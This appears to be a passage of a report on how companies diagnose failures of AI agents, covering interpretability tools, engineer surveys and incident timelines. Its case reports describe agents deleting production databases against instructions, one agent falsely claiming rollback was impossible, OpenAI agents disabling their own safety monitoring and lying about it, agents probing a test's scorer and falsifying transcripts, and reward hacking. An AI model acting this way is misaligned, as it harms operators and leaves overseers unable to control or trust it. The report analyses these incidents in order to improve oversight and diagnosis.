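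It is usually easier to check whether an agent's explanation leaves something out than whether it gives the agent's real reason for acting. If the agent tried to open a purchase order and failed, the trace should contain a tool call with an error. A company could automatically compare the trace with the agent's final message and flag any run in which the agent reported success after an unresolved error. This check would miss cases where a tool failed without raising an error or the agent never attempted the step.

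### Translating internal activity into text

At each of its layers, a language model represents every token of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a method called circuit tracing to study the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Newer methods produce descriptions that people can read directly.

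Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. The first turns an activation *h* into a written description *z*, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If *ĥ*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation, training reduces the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖².

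A description that allows an accurate reconstruction must contain much of the information in the activation. The finished systems recovered 60–80% of the variation in the original activations. But the formula rewards only reconstruction, so the researchers had to check separately whether the descriptions were true.

One of their cases resembles a failure that a company might see. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. An ordinary trace would show that the model had disregarded the tool's result, but not why. The translated activations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to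 an output, supported this.

A model's internal activity can also point to causes outside the run. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Translations of the internal activity suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. Even perfect traces might not have led a customer to this cause, because the evidence was in the supplier's training data.

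However, the translations contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the text the model was reading and found that broad themes were right more often than names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. They advise reading the translations for themes and confirming any conclusion by another method. Their checks don't cover claims about what the model was "thinking", which can't be compared with a source text as claims about the input can.

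Karvonen and colleagues found that tools for reading a model's activations don't yet help much with ordinary mistakes. They gave an AI investigator a transcript and asked whether a change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Three of these tools, including natural language autoencoders, did not improve the investigator's predictions. The autoencoder's translations almost always mentioned both the behaviour and the factor changed in the prompt, but they stated that the factor caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. The result is more convincing because all four researchers had helped to develop one of the tools they tested.

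The same kinds of tools had worked well when researchers deliberately trained a model to hide something, so they may be better at detecting a hidden tendency than at explaining an everyday error. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, describes a simpler use of internal activity in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). It built small classifiers that detect a signal accompanying reward hacking while the model is running. These classifiers could flag runs for a company to examine, but an engineer would still have to find the reason.

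### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities over the previous year. The team had mainly aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, which proved difficult. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

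Lindsey gives as one reason that written reasoning is becoming less useful. Another is the need to investigate unwanted behaviour by deployed models and explain its causes publicly, which often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" or which part of its context drove the decision. Operating teams ask much the same questions after a failure.

Anthropic already bases monitors in production on tools that translate internal activity, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic can also see its models' activations and training data, which its customers generally can't. A company that runs an open model on its own servers can use the tools Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released. Most others would have to ask their supplier to investigate and then judge an explanation they can't reproduce.

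### Which explanations count as evidence

For an operating team, the strongest evidence is usually a recorded fact or a measured change in behaviour. The model's own words, and translations of its internal activity, are better treated as leads to investigate.

| Explanation | How to use it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded input or tool result | Evidence of what the model received | Compare it with the source system |
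| Change in behaviour during live replay | Evidence of what influenced the model | Repeat it often enough, and make a comparison edit |
| Written reasoning that mentions a problem | Strong lead | Find the problem in the inputs or tool results |
| Written reasoning that mentions no problem | Weak reassurance | Check the tool results and the business records |
| Account given afterwards | Lead | Split it into claims and test each one |
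| Translation of internal activity | Lead | Look for recurring themes and confirm them by another method |

Suppose the engineer shows the accounts-payable agent the record of the second payment, and it replies, "I searched the supplier's payments, found no earlier payment of this invoice, and assumed the list was complete." The trace confirms the first two claims.

No record can show directly that the model "assumed the list was complete", but the live replay described earlier can test this explanation. If the note about the total is made more prominent and the model still pays in nearly every attempt, the assumption was probably not the reason it paid.

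For comparison, the engineer should also change something that ought not to matter, such as the supplier's name. If this stops as many payments as the more prominent note did, the model's behaviour at that step is unstable, and the result with the note is weak evidence about the cause.

The write-up should separate what the trace shows, what the replay supports and what only the agent's account supports. Otherwise a manager, or a customer with a legal right to an explanation, may mistake the agent's guess for a finding. If the company didn't save the inputs or the agent's state, nobody can test the agent's account, and the failure remains unexplained, however plausible that account sounds. The team may still believe it knows the cause, and would probably say so in a survey.

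## Surveys of engineers on visibility and diagnosis time

Several surveys in 2026 asked engineers how quickly they find the cause of a failure, or how well they can see what their AI systems are doing. The sponsors sell monitoring, debugging or workflow software, so they have an interest in the answers. Respondents also decide for themselves whether they found the right cause. A few researchers have published measured incident times for AI services, but these mostly cover recovery time rather than diagnosis time.

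### How long engineers say diagnosis takes

The most direct figures come from Inngest's *AI in Production* (2026), a survey of 130 back-end, full-stack and AI engineers. Inngest sells orchestration software, which runs multi-step jobs, saves their progress and retries failed steps. Inngest asked the engineers how long it typically takes to understand what went wrong when a workflow fails in production.

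| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes, with good tracing | 49 | 38% |
| Under an hour, with some digging | 70 | 54% |
| Hours of investigation | 6 | 5% |
| Often can't fully explain it | 5 | 4% |

More than nine in ten therefore say they usually understand a failure within an hour. That is plausible, since the experts who labelled the Who&When failures needed about 27 minutes per log. The survey result also counts against the stronger claim that poor records routinely leave teams unable to explain what happened.

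However, the question covers all workflows, including scheduled jobs that involve no AI. Of the 130 respondents, 42 had no AI in production, and the other 88 ran AI workflows that were not necessarily agents. The question is also about the typical case, so a team that explains nine failures within an hour and never explains the tenth would probably answer "under an hour", even though the tenth is the one that might worry its leaders.

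The answer option for the fastest diagnosis also combines speed with good tracing. An engineer who finds faults in minutes because the system is simple has to credit the tracing or choose a slower answer. This wording may explain some of the apparent link between good tools and fast diagnosis.

Inngest does not give separate diagnosis times for teams with and without AI, but answers to its other questions show little difference in how well the two groups understand their failures. Asked for the most common causes of failure, 8% of AI teams and 7% of the others said they couldn't tell because they had no observability. In answer to an open question about the biggest unsolved problem, 18% of AI teams and 21% of the others named observability. AI teams were more likely to have had an incident that customers noticed in the past 90 days (74% against 62%), but the groups are so small that the gap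 could easily be due to chance.

### Differences between monitoring tools

Inngest attributes the differences in diagnosis speed almost entirely to tools. Of the 70 respondents who used a dashboard built into their orchestration platform, 40% diagnosed failures in minutes, compared with 29% of those who relied on general monitoring products, such as Datadog, and had no such dashboard. Inngest reports that 1% of the first group and 11% of the second took hours to diagnose failures or couldn't explain them.

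These comparisons are weak. A caption elsewhere in the publication gives the slow-or-unexplained share for built-in dashboards as 5%, which would make the difference about twofold. At most 60 respondents had no built-in dashboard, so the 11% represents at most about six people. The gap between 40% and 29% could also be due to chance, since random variation would produce a gap that size about one time in five even with the largest possible comparison group.

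Seven respondents had no structured observability. Three of them diagnosed failures in minutes and two often couldn't explain them at all. Seven people are too few to establish much, but the three quick diagnoses suggest that a simple system may need little monitoring.

The sample also leans towards Inngest's customers, since 39 of the 88 AI teams used its product. Customers who chose a platform partly for its dashboard may well rate the dashboard highly.

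Complaints about tracing don't necessarily mean slower diagnosis. Although 26% of respondents said that agent frameworks (ready-made software for building agents) make failures harder to trace, teams that used frameworks reported nearly the same diagnosis times as teams that called models directly.

### Diagnosis speed and confidence

Inngest also collected data that bear closely on the link between failed diagnosis and lost confidence. It asked the 88 AI teams how confident they were that their setup could reliably handle two to three times its current AI workload. Of the 73 that were very or somewhat confident, 31 (42%) diagnosed failures in minutes, compared with 2 of the 15 (13%) that were not.

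Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a probability of about 0.04 that a split at least this uneven would occur if speed and confidence were unrelated. This is just under the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. If one more of the 15 unconfident respondents had diagnosed failures in minutes, the probability would have been about 0.15, and Inngest's result would not have been significant.

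Diagnosis speed was also only one of 16 factors and combinations in Inngest's chart. If none of them was related to confidence and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result with a probability below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95<sup>16</sup>, or 56%. The tests overlap, so the true figure is probably lower. A strict correction for 16 tests would require a probability below about 0.003. Even the strongest result involving speed, with a probability of about 0.009, misses this threshold. In that result, 23 of the 73 confident teams both diagnosed failures in minutes and tested their AI's outputs in production, while none of the 15 other teams did both.

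The chart also contains mistakes. Its rows for teams without a tool repeat percentages from the rows for teams with one, and some percentages don't match the differences printed beside them. Inngest states that no team with over 500 engineers "reported any confidence", but its figures show 8 of the 11 largest teams were somewhat confident.

Even with better statistics, Inngest's survey would measure engineers' belief that a system can handle more traffic, which is different from leaders' confidence in agents. A team with a simple system is likely to find faults quickly and to expect few problems as it grows, even if neither causes the other. Inngest also didn't ask whether anyone had lost confidence after a failure that the team couldn't explain. The result is compatible with the claim but adds very little support to it.

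### How well teams can trace their agents

Monte Carlo, which sells monitoring for data and AI systems, surveyed 260 engineers and leaders specifically about agents for *Agents in Production* (2026). All worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. *New Monte Carlo Research* (Sekuj, 2026) reports that 47% of the engineers and architects said their systems were easy to trace from end to end when something went wrong. Most of the others pieced together several tools and logs or traced the failure with a lot of manual effort.

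This is compatible with Inngest's more positive result, because a team that has to combine four logs by hand might still find the cause in 50 minutes.

Monte Carlo's survey also suggests that the first problem is often detecting faults. In the survey, 52% of builders said they find out about faults from customer complaints and 42% through manual engineering work, both more common than automated detection. Better traces would help these teams explain a failure after a customer complains, but wouldn't by themselves help them detect it sooner.

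*Announcing the 2026 Observability Forecast* (Young, 2026) describes a survey of 2,575 IT and engineering leaders and practitioners for New Relic, another monitoring company. A quarter of organisations had put agents into production with no monitoring. This supports the first step in the argument, that agents often leave inadequate records. However, the survey covers outages of every kind and doesn't show how long failures of unmonitored agents take to diagnose.

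Slow diagnosis does more harm when a company can't stop the agent in the meantime. Among builders who felt their company had deployed agents too quickly, 36% couldn't disable a failing agent or return to an earlier version within minutes. An accounts-payable agent with a faulty search could keep paying invoices twice while engineers looked for the cause.

### Leaders and builders see different systems

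In Monte Carlo's survey, leaders were more likely than builders to report that their organisations review incidents and can automatically return to an earlier version. They were also more likely to say their organisation had documented, agreed criteria for when an agent is ready for use (58% of leaders, compared with 46% of builders).

Sekuj reports that senior leaders were the most confident in their visibility, citing the 82% who said they had clear authority to intervene. But authority to stop an agent doesn't help anyone see what it is doing. Half of the same leaders had already discovered an agent using data or systems they hadn't known about.

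If leaders generally overestimate how well their teams can trace agents, unexplained failures may affect their confidence less than the claim assumes. A leader who never hears that the cause is unknown has no reason to react to it. But discovering that nobody can explain a serious failure might be a greater shock to a leader who thought the system was well monitored. Monte Carlo's figures can't show which effect is more likely, because the leaders and builders may work for different companies and Sekuj doesn't give the size of each group.

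### Who investigates and who pays

Splunk, a monitoring company owned by Cisco, surveyed 2,050 IT operations and engineering professionals in ten countries. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* that 85% of respondents considered it important to see when a model invents an answer, but only 58% said they could reliably catch it. About half said their monitoring tools weren't built to watch AI.

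In 38% of cases, the organisation also hadn't decided who was responsible for monitoring AI. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, added that 42% said their main difficulty was that another team was responsible for it. Unclear responsibility can lengthen diagnosis even when the records are good, because someone first has to work out who should read them. If the double payment from earlier sections was assigned to the finance systems team, that team might spend days checking the ledger before asking the agent's developers to look at the payment search.

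In Splunk's survey, 57% of organisations spent more on monitoring than on the infrastructure it monitored, and half had received an unexpected telemetry bill that year. According to a Splunk executive cited in *AI agents drive up telemetry costs, complicate network observability* (Dubie, 2026), an agent in production emits four to five times as much data. Companies that respond by storing less will have less complete records when something fails. High bills could also make leaders reluctant to expand their use of agents, even without unexplained failures, so studies of confidence and investment would need to account for cost.

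### Faults in code that AI wrote

Undo, which sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that 81% had experienced a production incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The leaders said their engineers spend an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code.

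These figures concern faults in code that AI helped to write, so they are not evidence about agents in business processes. Such code follows fixed instructions once it is running. Engineers may still struggle to understand it, and the leaders estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it. But a better trace of an accounts-payable agent would not help them fix a bug in a trading platform.

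The 16.9 hours don't measure diagnosis time either, because the total could be high if each fault takes a long time to explain or if there are many faults. Stokel-Walker gives no comparable figure from before the companies adopted AI tools, so the total can't show how much of the debugging is due to AI. Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026), a survey of 200 directors and more senior leaders, found that 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production even after passing quality checks, but it doesn't give a time for each fault either.

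The two kinds of failure can occur together when an agent maintains a company's software. For example, an agent might change the code that calculates sales tax and cause customers to be overcharged. A debugger can show how the new code produces the wrong amount, but engineers need the agent's trace to see why it made the change. It may have read an outdated tax table. If engineers fix only the code, the agent could repeat the mistake.

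### Agents that diagnose other systems

Companies also increasingly use agents to investigate failures. In Splunk's survey, 62% of respondents frequently relied on agents to work out why a system had broken, but 56% couldn't measure the quality of the agents' output. Still, 86% said AI had helped them detect problems faster.

Fourteen percent of respondents had the opposite experience, though the two press accounts describe it differently. Pogorelec reports that recovery had become slower, while Palmer reports that problems had become harder to detect and resolve. Both mention the time engineers spend checking an agent's conclusions before trusting them.

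In Undo's survey, 93% of leaders said an AI hallucination had led someone to misdiagnose the root cause of a problem, which is a reason to check AI output. A company counts after a single case, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens. Teams that accept a wrong diagnosis may also report that they explained the failure quickly.

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) used agent transcripts and the history of code changes to study how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, diagnosed and fixed real database incidents in a message-sending system at a large technology company. Security measures such as private networks and restricted accounts kept the agent from reaching live data directly.

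In five incidents, the cause depended on operations running at the same time, which is hard to see from the code alone, and the agent lacked access to relevant information. Its wrong guesses were reasonable inferences from what it could see, but each one meant a full cycle of releasing a change and finding that it didn't work.

The database study is some of the best evidence from a live system that missing information makes diagnosis slower as well as less accurate. It is consistent with the TraceElephant experiment, in which the same investigator did worse when researchers removed the inputs from its records. But the database study made no such comparison. It followed one agent in one system, and the failures were in a database, not in an agent's decisions.

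In a Lightrun survey reported by IT Brief UK, 97% of engineering leaders believed diagnostic agents lacked significant visibility into running systems. In 54% of the serious incidents they resolved, teams relied on what experienced staff already knew instead of evidence from diagnostic agents or monitoring tools. A company that depends on this knowledge can appear to diagnose failures well until those staff leave.

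Many leaders want agents to make repairs despite doubts about diagnosis. Grafana Labs' *The State of Observability, 2026* (2026), a survey of 300 IT and engineering decision-makers by another monitoring company, found that 52% were comfortable letting AI fully resolve incidents on its own. When asked what would increase their trust in AI's findings about their systems, 45% chose both accuracy and explainability. These are stated preferences, and respondents could ask for more explanation without giving anything up.

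### Measured times from deployed services

Measured incident data avoid some of the problems of memory and self-assessment. But most published figures cover services that run language models, and a model can work normally while an agent using it pays an invoice twice.

Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 serious incidents at Microsoft between April and June 2025. In April, a quarter of incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate. In May, that threshold rose to about 49 hours, which the researchers attribute to manual repairs. They define diagnosis time separately but discuss hours only for mitigation.

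These times, which look far worse than the answers to Inngest's survey, measure something different. Ranganathan and colleagues include only serious incidents and measure from when the failure begins until engineers have dealt with its effects. An engineer could understand such a failure in 40 minutes and then spend two days testing and releasing a repair. In 75 of the 156 cases, though, the incident ended without a repair or any other action beyond monitoring, often because the problem was temporary or the service recovered by itself.

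In the earlier Microsoft records that Chen and colleagues analysed, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services. The monitors also raised more false alarms for the generative AI services, at 11.0% against 3.8%, and false alarms leave engineers less time for real failures.

Generative AI incidents took longer to mitigate at every level of severity and with every type of repair, so differences in severity or repair type don't fully explain the gap. Chen and colleagues attribute part of it to the difficulty of finding root causes, since an unexpected answer from a model might come from a faulty chip, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's misuse. Incidents with a troubleshooting guide ended sooner, which suggests that prior knowledge of a failure, as well as good records, can save time. But 45.9% of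 the generative AI services were still in development or preview, so their immaturity may explain much of the gap in mitigation time. The data end in February 2024, and monitoring may have improved since. Automated systems detected about 74% of the 2025 incidents, but these were all serious cases, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

When an outage at a model supplier stops a company's agents, the company may learn the reason from the supplier's status page within minutes but still wait hours for the service to return. *AIDA* (Wenbin Wu, 2026) compiles a registry of outages from suppliers' status pages and incident reports. Between January 2025 and October 2026, 17 suppliers had 709 disruptions lasting between one hour and 24 hours, for a total of 2,586.5 hours. The average was roughly 3.6 hours, excluding shorter and longer outages.

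In the personal-assistant system that Wei Wu operates, by contrast, a backup to an external drive kept failing with a permission error, and the data ruled out six successive explanations over several weeks. A security restriction in the operating system was blocking both the backup and the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the investigators recorded as normal. They found the cause only when they read the operating system's audit log. Wei Wu lists this case as 60 days of silence but elsewhere calls it a 60-day investigation, so the figure seems to combine detection and diagnosis time.

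In another of Wei Wu's cases, a daily summary failed for two days with the message "502: Bad Gateway" because a model supplier's free allowance had run out. The supplier's original reply included this information, but three pieces of software each passed on less of it than they had received. Recording the first error in full would have made the cause obvious.

In both cases, poor records delayed a diagnosis in a running system, although neither failure began with a decision by the model. Adding tools isn't always enough. The backup investigators had several, which misled them because a blocked search looked the same as one that had found nothing. Wei Wu's tools now label a blocked search as "sandbox denied".

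## Case reports of agent failures

A few agent failures have public timelines that show when someone noticed the fault, when they found the cause and what leaders did next. Most of those from 2025 and 2026 involve agents that write code or manage servers. This is core work for any company that depends on its own software, but it differs from processes such as paying invoices or settling claims.

### Three deleted databases

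In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code on request. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, but the agent deleted the production database, which held the live data. SFist (2025) reports that the agent described this as a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked" and disregarded an instruction to show all proposed changes first.

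The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved version, was impossible. In posts of 18 July that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin repeated this and then added that "the rollback did work". The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described the feature and listed database changes among the things it reverses. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the company might have given up on recoverable data. The false statement was about recovery, though, and does not explain why the deletion happened.

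Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, soon explained that an agent working on a development version of the application could reach live data. By 23 July, when Fortune (2025) covered the case, Replit was separating development and live databases, improving rollback and adding a mode that lets the agent plan without touching live code. The agent's access to live data explains how it was able to delete the data, but the main public evidence for why it did so during a freeze is its own claim that it panicked.

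Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data skills. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to deploy changes to another website through Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems to match a written description. He planned for the new site to share DataTalks.Club's infrastructure, which Claude had advised against, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*. The agent wiped the production systems of DataTalks.Club's course platform, including two and a half years of students' work and the automated snapshots of it. Grigorev (2026) writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that the full recovery took about 24 hours, with help from AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

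Fortune (2026) traces the failure to a small mistake in setting up a new laptop, which led the automation to treat the live systems as safe to delete when it should only have cleaned up duplicates. An investigator needs to know the state of the laptop and of Terraform to find this mistake. A trace of the model's messages alone might show only a sensible request to remove duplicates, followed by the deletion of the live systems.

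PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and tracking vehicles. In April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database and the backups stored with it during a routine task. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day that the deletion took nine seconds and a single command to Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours and brought some rental companies to a halt, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Botcrawl reports that until Railway recovered the data, PocketOS relied on a backup that was three months old and used payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails to fill the gaps in its customers' records.

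When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent produced what Crane calls a "written confession" that listed the safety rules it had broken. According to Botcrawl, the agent stated that it had guessed, had not verified which storage volume it was deleting and had skipped the relevant documentation. A full trace could confirm the last two claims, because it would contain no step in which the agent looked up the volume or opened the documentation. A trace alone can't confirm that the agent guessed, because that is a claim about why it chose the command. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent had production-level access and that Crane blamed "systemic failures" rather than one mistaken command.

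Lemkin and Crane knew within days what had gone wrong, and Grigorev within weeks at most. A missing database is hard to overlook, and often a single command had deleted it. A duplicate payment is much easier to miss, and nothing about it shows which step caused it. Preventing another deletion also didn't require knowing why the model deleted the data, because an agent that can't reach live data can't delete it.

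### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout. On 5 March, an outage of about six hours stopped customers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, puts lost orders at about 120,000 for the 2 March incident and 6.3 million for the 5 March outage. According to the documents, Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was one of the triggers on 2 March, and a change that went live without the formal documentation and approval process caused the 5 March outage.

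Amazon seems to have found an initial cause for the larger outage quickly. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, and that Amazon said at the time that "a software code deployment" was responsible. The argument about AI came the following week, when Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, had staff review the outages at a regular meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times, which saw two versions of a document for that meeting. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed the reference before the meeting, perhaps to correct an error or to avoid embarrassment.

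Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, probably the one on 2 March, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless calls the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems let an engineer's error have a wider effect than it should have.

Both sides could have their facts right and still disagree about the cause. The two benchmark definitions described earlier lead to the same disagreement, because under one, the decisive step would be the tool's advice, and under the other, it would be the weak safeguard. An executive who read the first version of the document would have formed a different view of the company's AI tools from one who heard only Amazon's public account.

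To blame an outdated wiki page, someone at Amazon must have known, from a log or the engineer's memory, what the tool had read. The broader suggestion that AI-assisted changes lay behind a trend is much harder to check, because it requires a record of which changes an AI tool had influenced and the failure rates of changes made with and without AI. If engineers used AI for 80% of changes and those changes were as safe as the rest, about 80% of the outages caused by changes would still involve AI. Amazon had also laid off about 30,000 corporate staff since October, which may have affected reliability.

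Accounts of Amazon's response also conflict. NDTV reports a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that can directly affect customers, with two reviewers for each change and compulsory documentation. According to Rogelberg, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior colleague to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. That denial would be consistent with a reset that applied to every change, with or without AI. Treadwell also promised investment in "both deterministic and agentic safeguards", so Amazon planned to use more agents as part of the remedy.

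### Two investigations at OpenAI

Unlike Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane, OpenAI can examine its models as well as the records of what its agents did. In October 2026 it described two agents that had weakened its internal safety monitoring during coding work. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI dates the first case to 3 October and the discovery of the second to 6 October. On 20 October it still had no "satisfying explanation", though it suggested the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence.

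A payments department with the same evidence might well have concluded that the agent had misread an instruction and closed the case, but OpenAI wanted to know why its models would read an instruction that way. Whether a failure counts as unexplained therefore depends partly on how deep an explanation the team wants. Better traces would not necessarily have been enough to answer OpenAI's question. Hochstein expects such behaviour to become harder to reason about, because more advanced models will act in more complex ways without becoming more like people.

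The other investigation concerned a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test. The company invited in two staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, who spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another. It concludes that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The Decoder, summarising OpenAI's initial disclosure, had reported that they were trying to steal solutions.

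With more data and time, the investigators also corrected their own mistakes. They first thought that a word appearing throughout the messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts for that visit, after METR pointed out gaps in the earlier data.

The records still had flaws. Some of the agents' communication was missing, and agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. Because there was so much text, the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as "often-unreliable". METR also inferred the agents' motives partly from their written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect their actual reasoning. The report came out 46 days after the attack began, and the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access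 to AI models, far more than a company would spend to explain a duplicate invoice.

### What leaders did next

These cases don't show that companies cut their use of agents most after the failures they could explain least. However, the cases are too few and too different from one another to rule out that pattern, which we would expect if companies pull back because they can't explain a failure.

Lemkin lost confidence immediately. In a post quoted by The Stack, he asked how anyone could "use it in production if it ignores all orders". He was complaining about disobedience and lost data, and a better explanation of the model's reasoning might not have satisfied him. Masad announced the fixes and also offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist. Posts written on the day of a failure show how angry a customer is, but not whether the customer will still be using the service months later.

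Grigorev took responsibility for the deletion rather than blaming the AI. Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* presents limiting access as more important than trying to block every dangerous command. In the PocketOS case, the clearest change came from the supplier, Railway, which now delays deletions requested through its API, according to Botcrawl. It is not publicly known whether PocketOS gave its agents less work afterwards.

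The effects of cost, publicity and repetition can't be separated at Amazon because the outages were expensive, visible to customers and close together. In messages to staff, Treadwell emphasised the site's poor availability and the run of incidents. Amazon lost about 50 times as many orders in the 5 March outage as in the 2 March incident, and the internal documents attribute the 5 March outage to a skipped approval process. Amazon might therefore have tightened its rules even if no AI tool had been involved. Rogelberg reports that Amazon's projected capital spending rose from $131 billion in 2025 to $200 billion in 2026. That total covers far more than agents and can't be read as a reaction to the outages, but it doesn't suggest that Amazon is retreating from AI.

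An earlier incident suggests that a company may add restrictions even after a failure that does little damage. In December 2025 part of AWS failed, and the Financial Times blamed an AI coding tool. In a public statement quoted by GeekWire, Amazon instead blamed a misconfigured role, which it said could have happened with any developer tool, and added that no customers had inquired about the disruption. Amazon still made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, although by its own account it knew the cause and suffered little damage. Amazon was defending itself against unwelcome press coverage, so its statement may understate the damage.

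Ford is the clearest example of a company narrowing its use of AI, though the case involves automated quality systems rather than agents. Illingworth (2026), in *The Work AI Handed Back*, reports that in June Ford put 350 experienced engineers back on vehicle quality. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, explained that the company had mistakenly thought that introducing AI and feeding it the design requirements would produce a high-quality product. Ford's leaders pulled back because they believed they understood what had gone wrong, which suggests that in a case like this a good explanation lowers confidence.

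OpenAI's October incidents are the only ones here that the responsible team openly describes as unexplained. OpenAI reportedly responded by making monitoring harder to disable and developing tests for the behaviour, with no mention of using fewer agents. But according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI did not class the incidents among its most severe, which may be enough to explain its mild response. OpenAI's business also depends on these models, so its reaction is a poor guide to what an insurer would do.

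An explanation may affect the kind of restriction that follows a failure more than whether one follows. Once Replit knew that a development agent could reach live data, it could block that access and leave the rest of the service alone. A company that doesn't know why its agent failed has to choose between a broad restriction and none. Unexplained failures could plausibly lead to broader restrictions for this reason, but these cases include no pair of similar failures, one explained and one unexplained, that could test it. The three database deletions did similar enough damage to compare, but the immediate cause was found in all three. Two of them also involved founders running small businesses who dealt with the failure themselves, so they can't show how a finance director reacts when an engineer reports that nobody knows what happened.

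### Why published cases are mostly dramatic

Press coverage can overrepresent dramatic agent failures, because companies rarely have to disclose their agents' mistakes and journalists look for good stories, such as a nine-second deletion followed by a written confession. Suppose that companies have 1,000 quiet failures, such as duplicate payments, for every ten dramatic ones, and that the press reports 0.2% of the quiet failures and half of the dramatic ones. Readers would see two quiet failures and five dramatic ones, so dramatic failures would make up 71% of published cases but only about 1% of all failures.

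Public collections of incidents tend to have the same bias, because they depend on what people report. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classifies the deletion as an incident because it directly harmed the company and its customers. An overpayment that a supplier returns a few weeks later would probably never appear in the monitor. Counting the entries in such a collection can show which kinds of failure people report, but not how often agents fail, because the collection omits successful runs and unreported failures.

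Quiet failures sometimes become public, usually because an outsider notices them. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) describes one such case. Around Christmas 2025, Sarah Burzio, who owns a stationery business and doesn't sell on Amazon, began receiving orders from unfamiliar addresses connected with the company. An experimental Amazon AI tool had duplicated her shop's listings, and Amazon was buying the products on behalf of its customers. Burzio welcomed the orders at first, but then people complained about errors. The case is closer to everyday commerce than a deleted database, and its timeline is much vaguer because it starts when Burzio noticed odd orders, not when the tool made its first mistake.

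This selection affects the evidence on diagnosis as well as damage. Sudden failures are easy to notice and often easy to trace to one command, so published cases probably understate how long quiet failures take to explain. These cases may also exaggerate how strongly leaders react, because a founder whose customers can't operate has to act that day. As with the incident collections described earlier, failures that nobody explained are especially likely to be missing.

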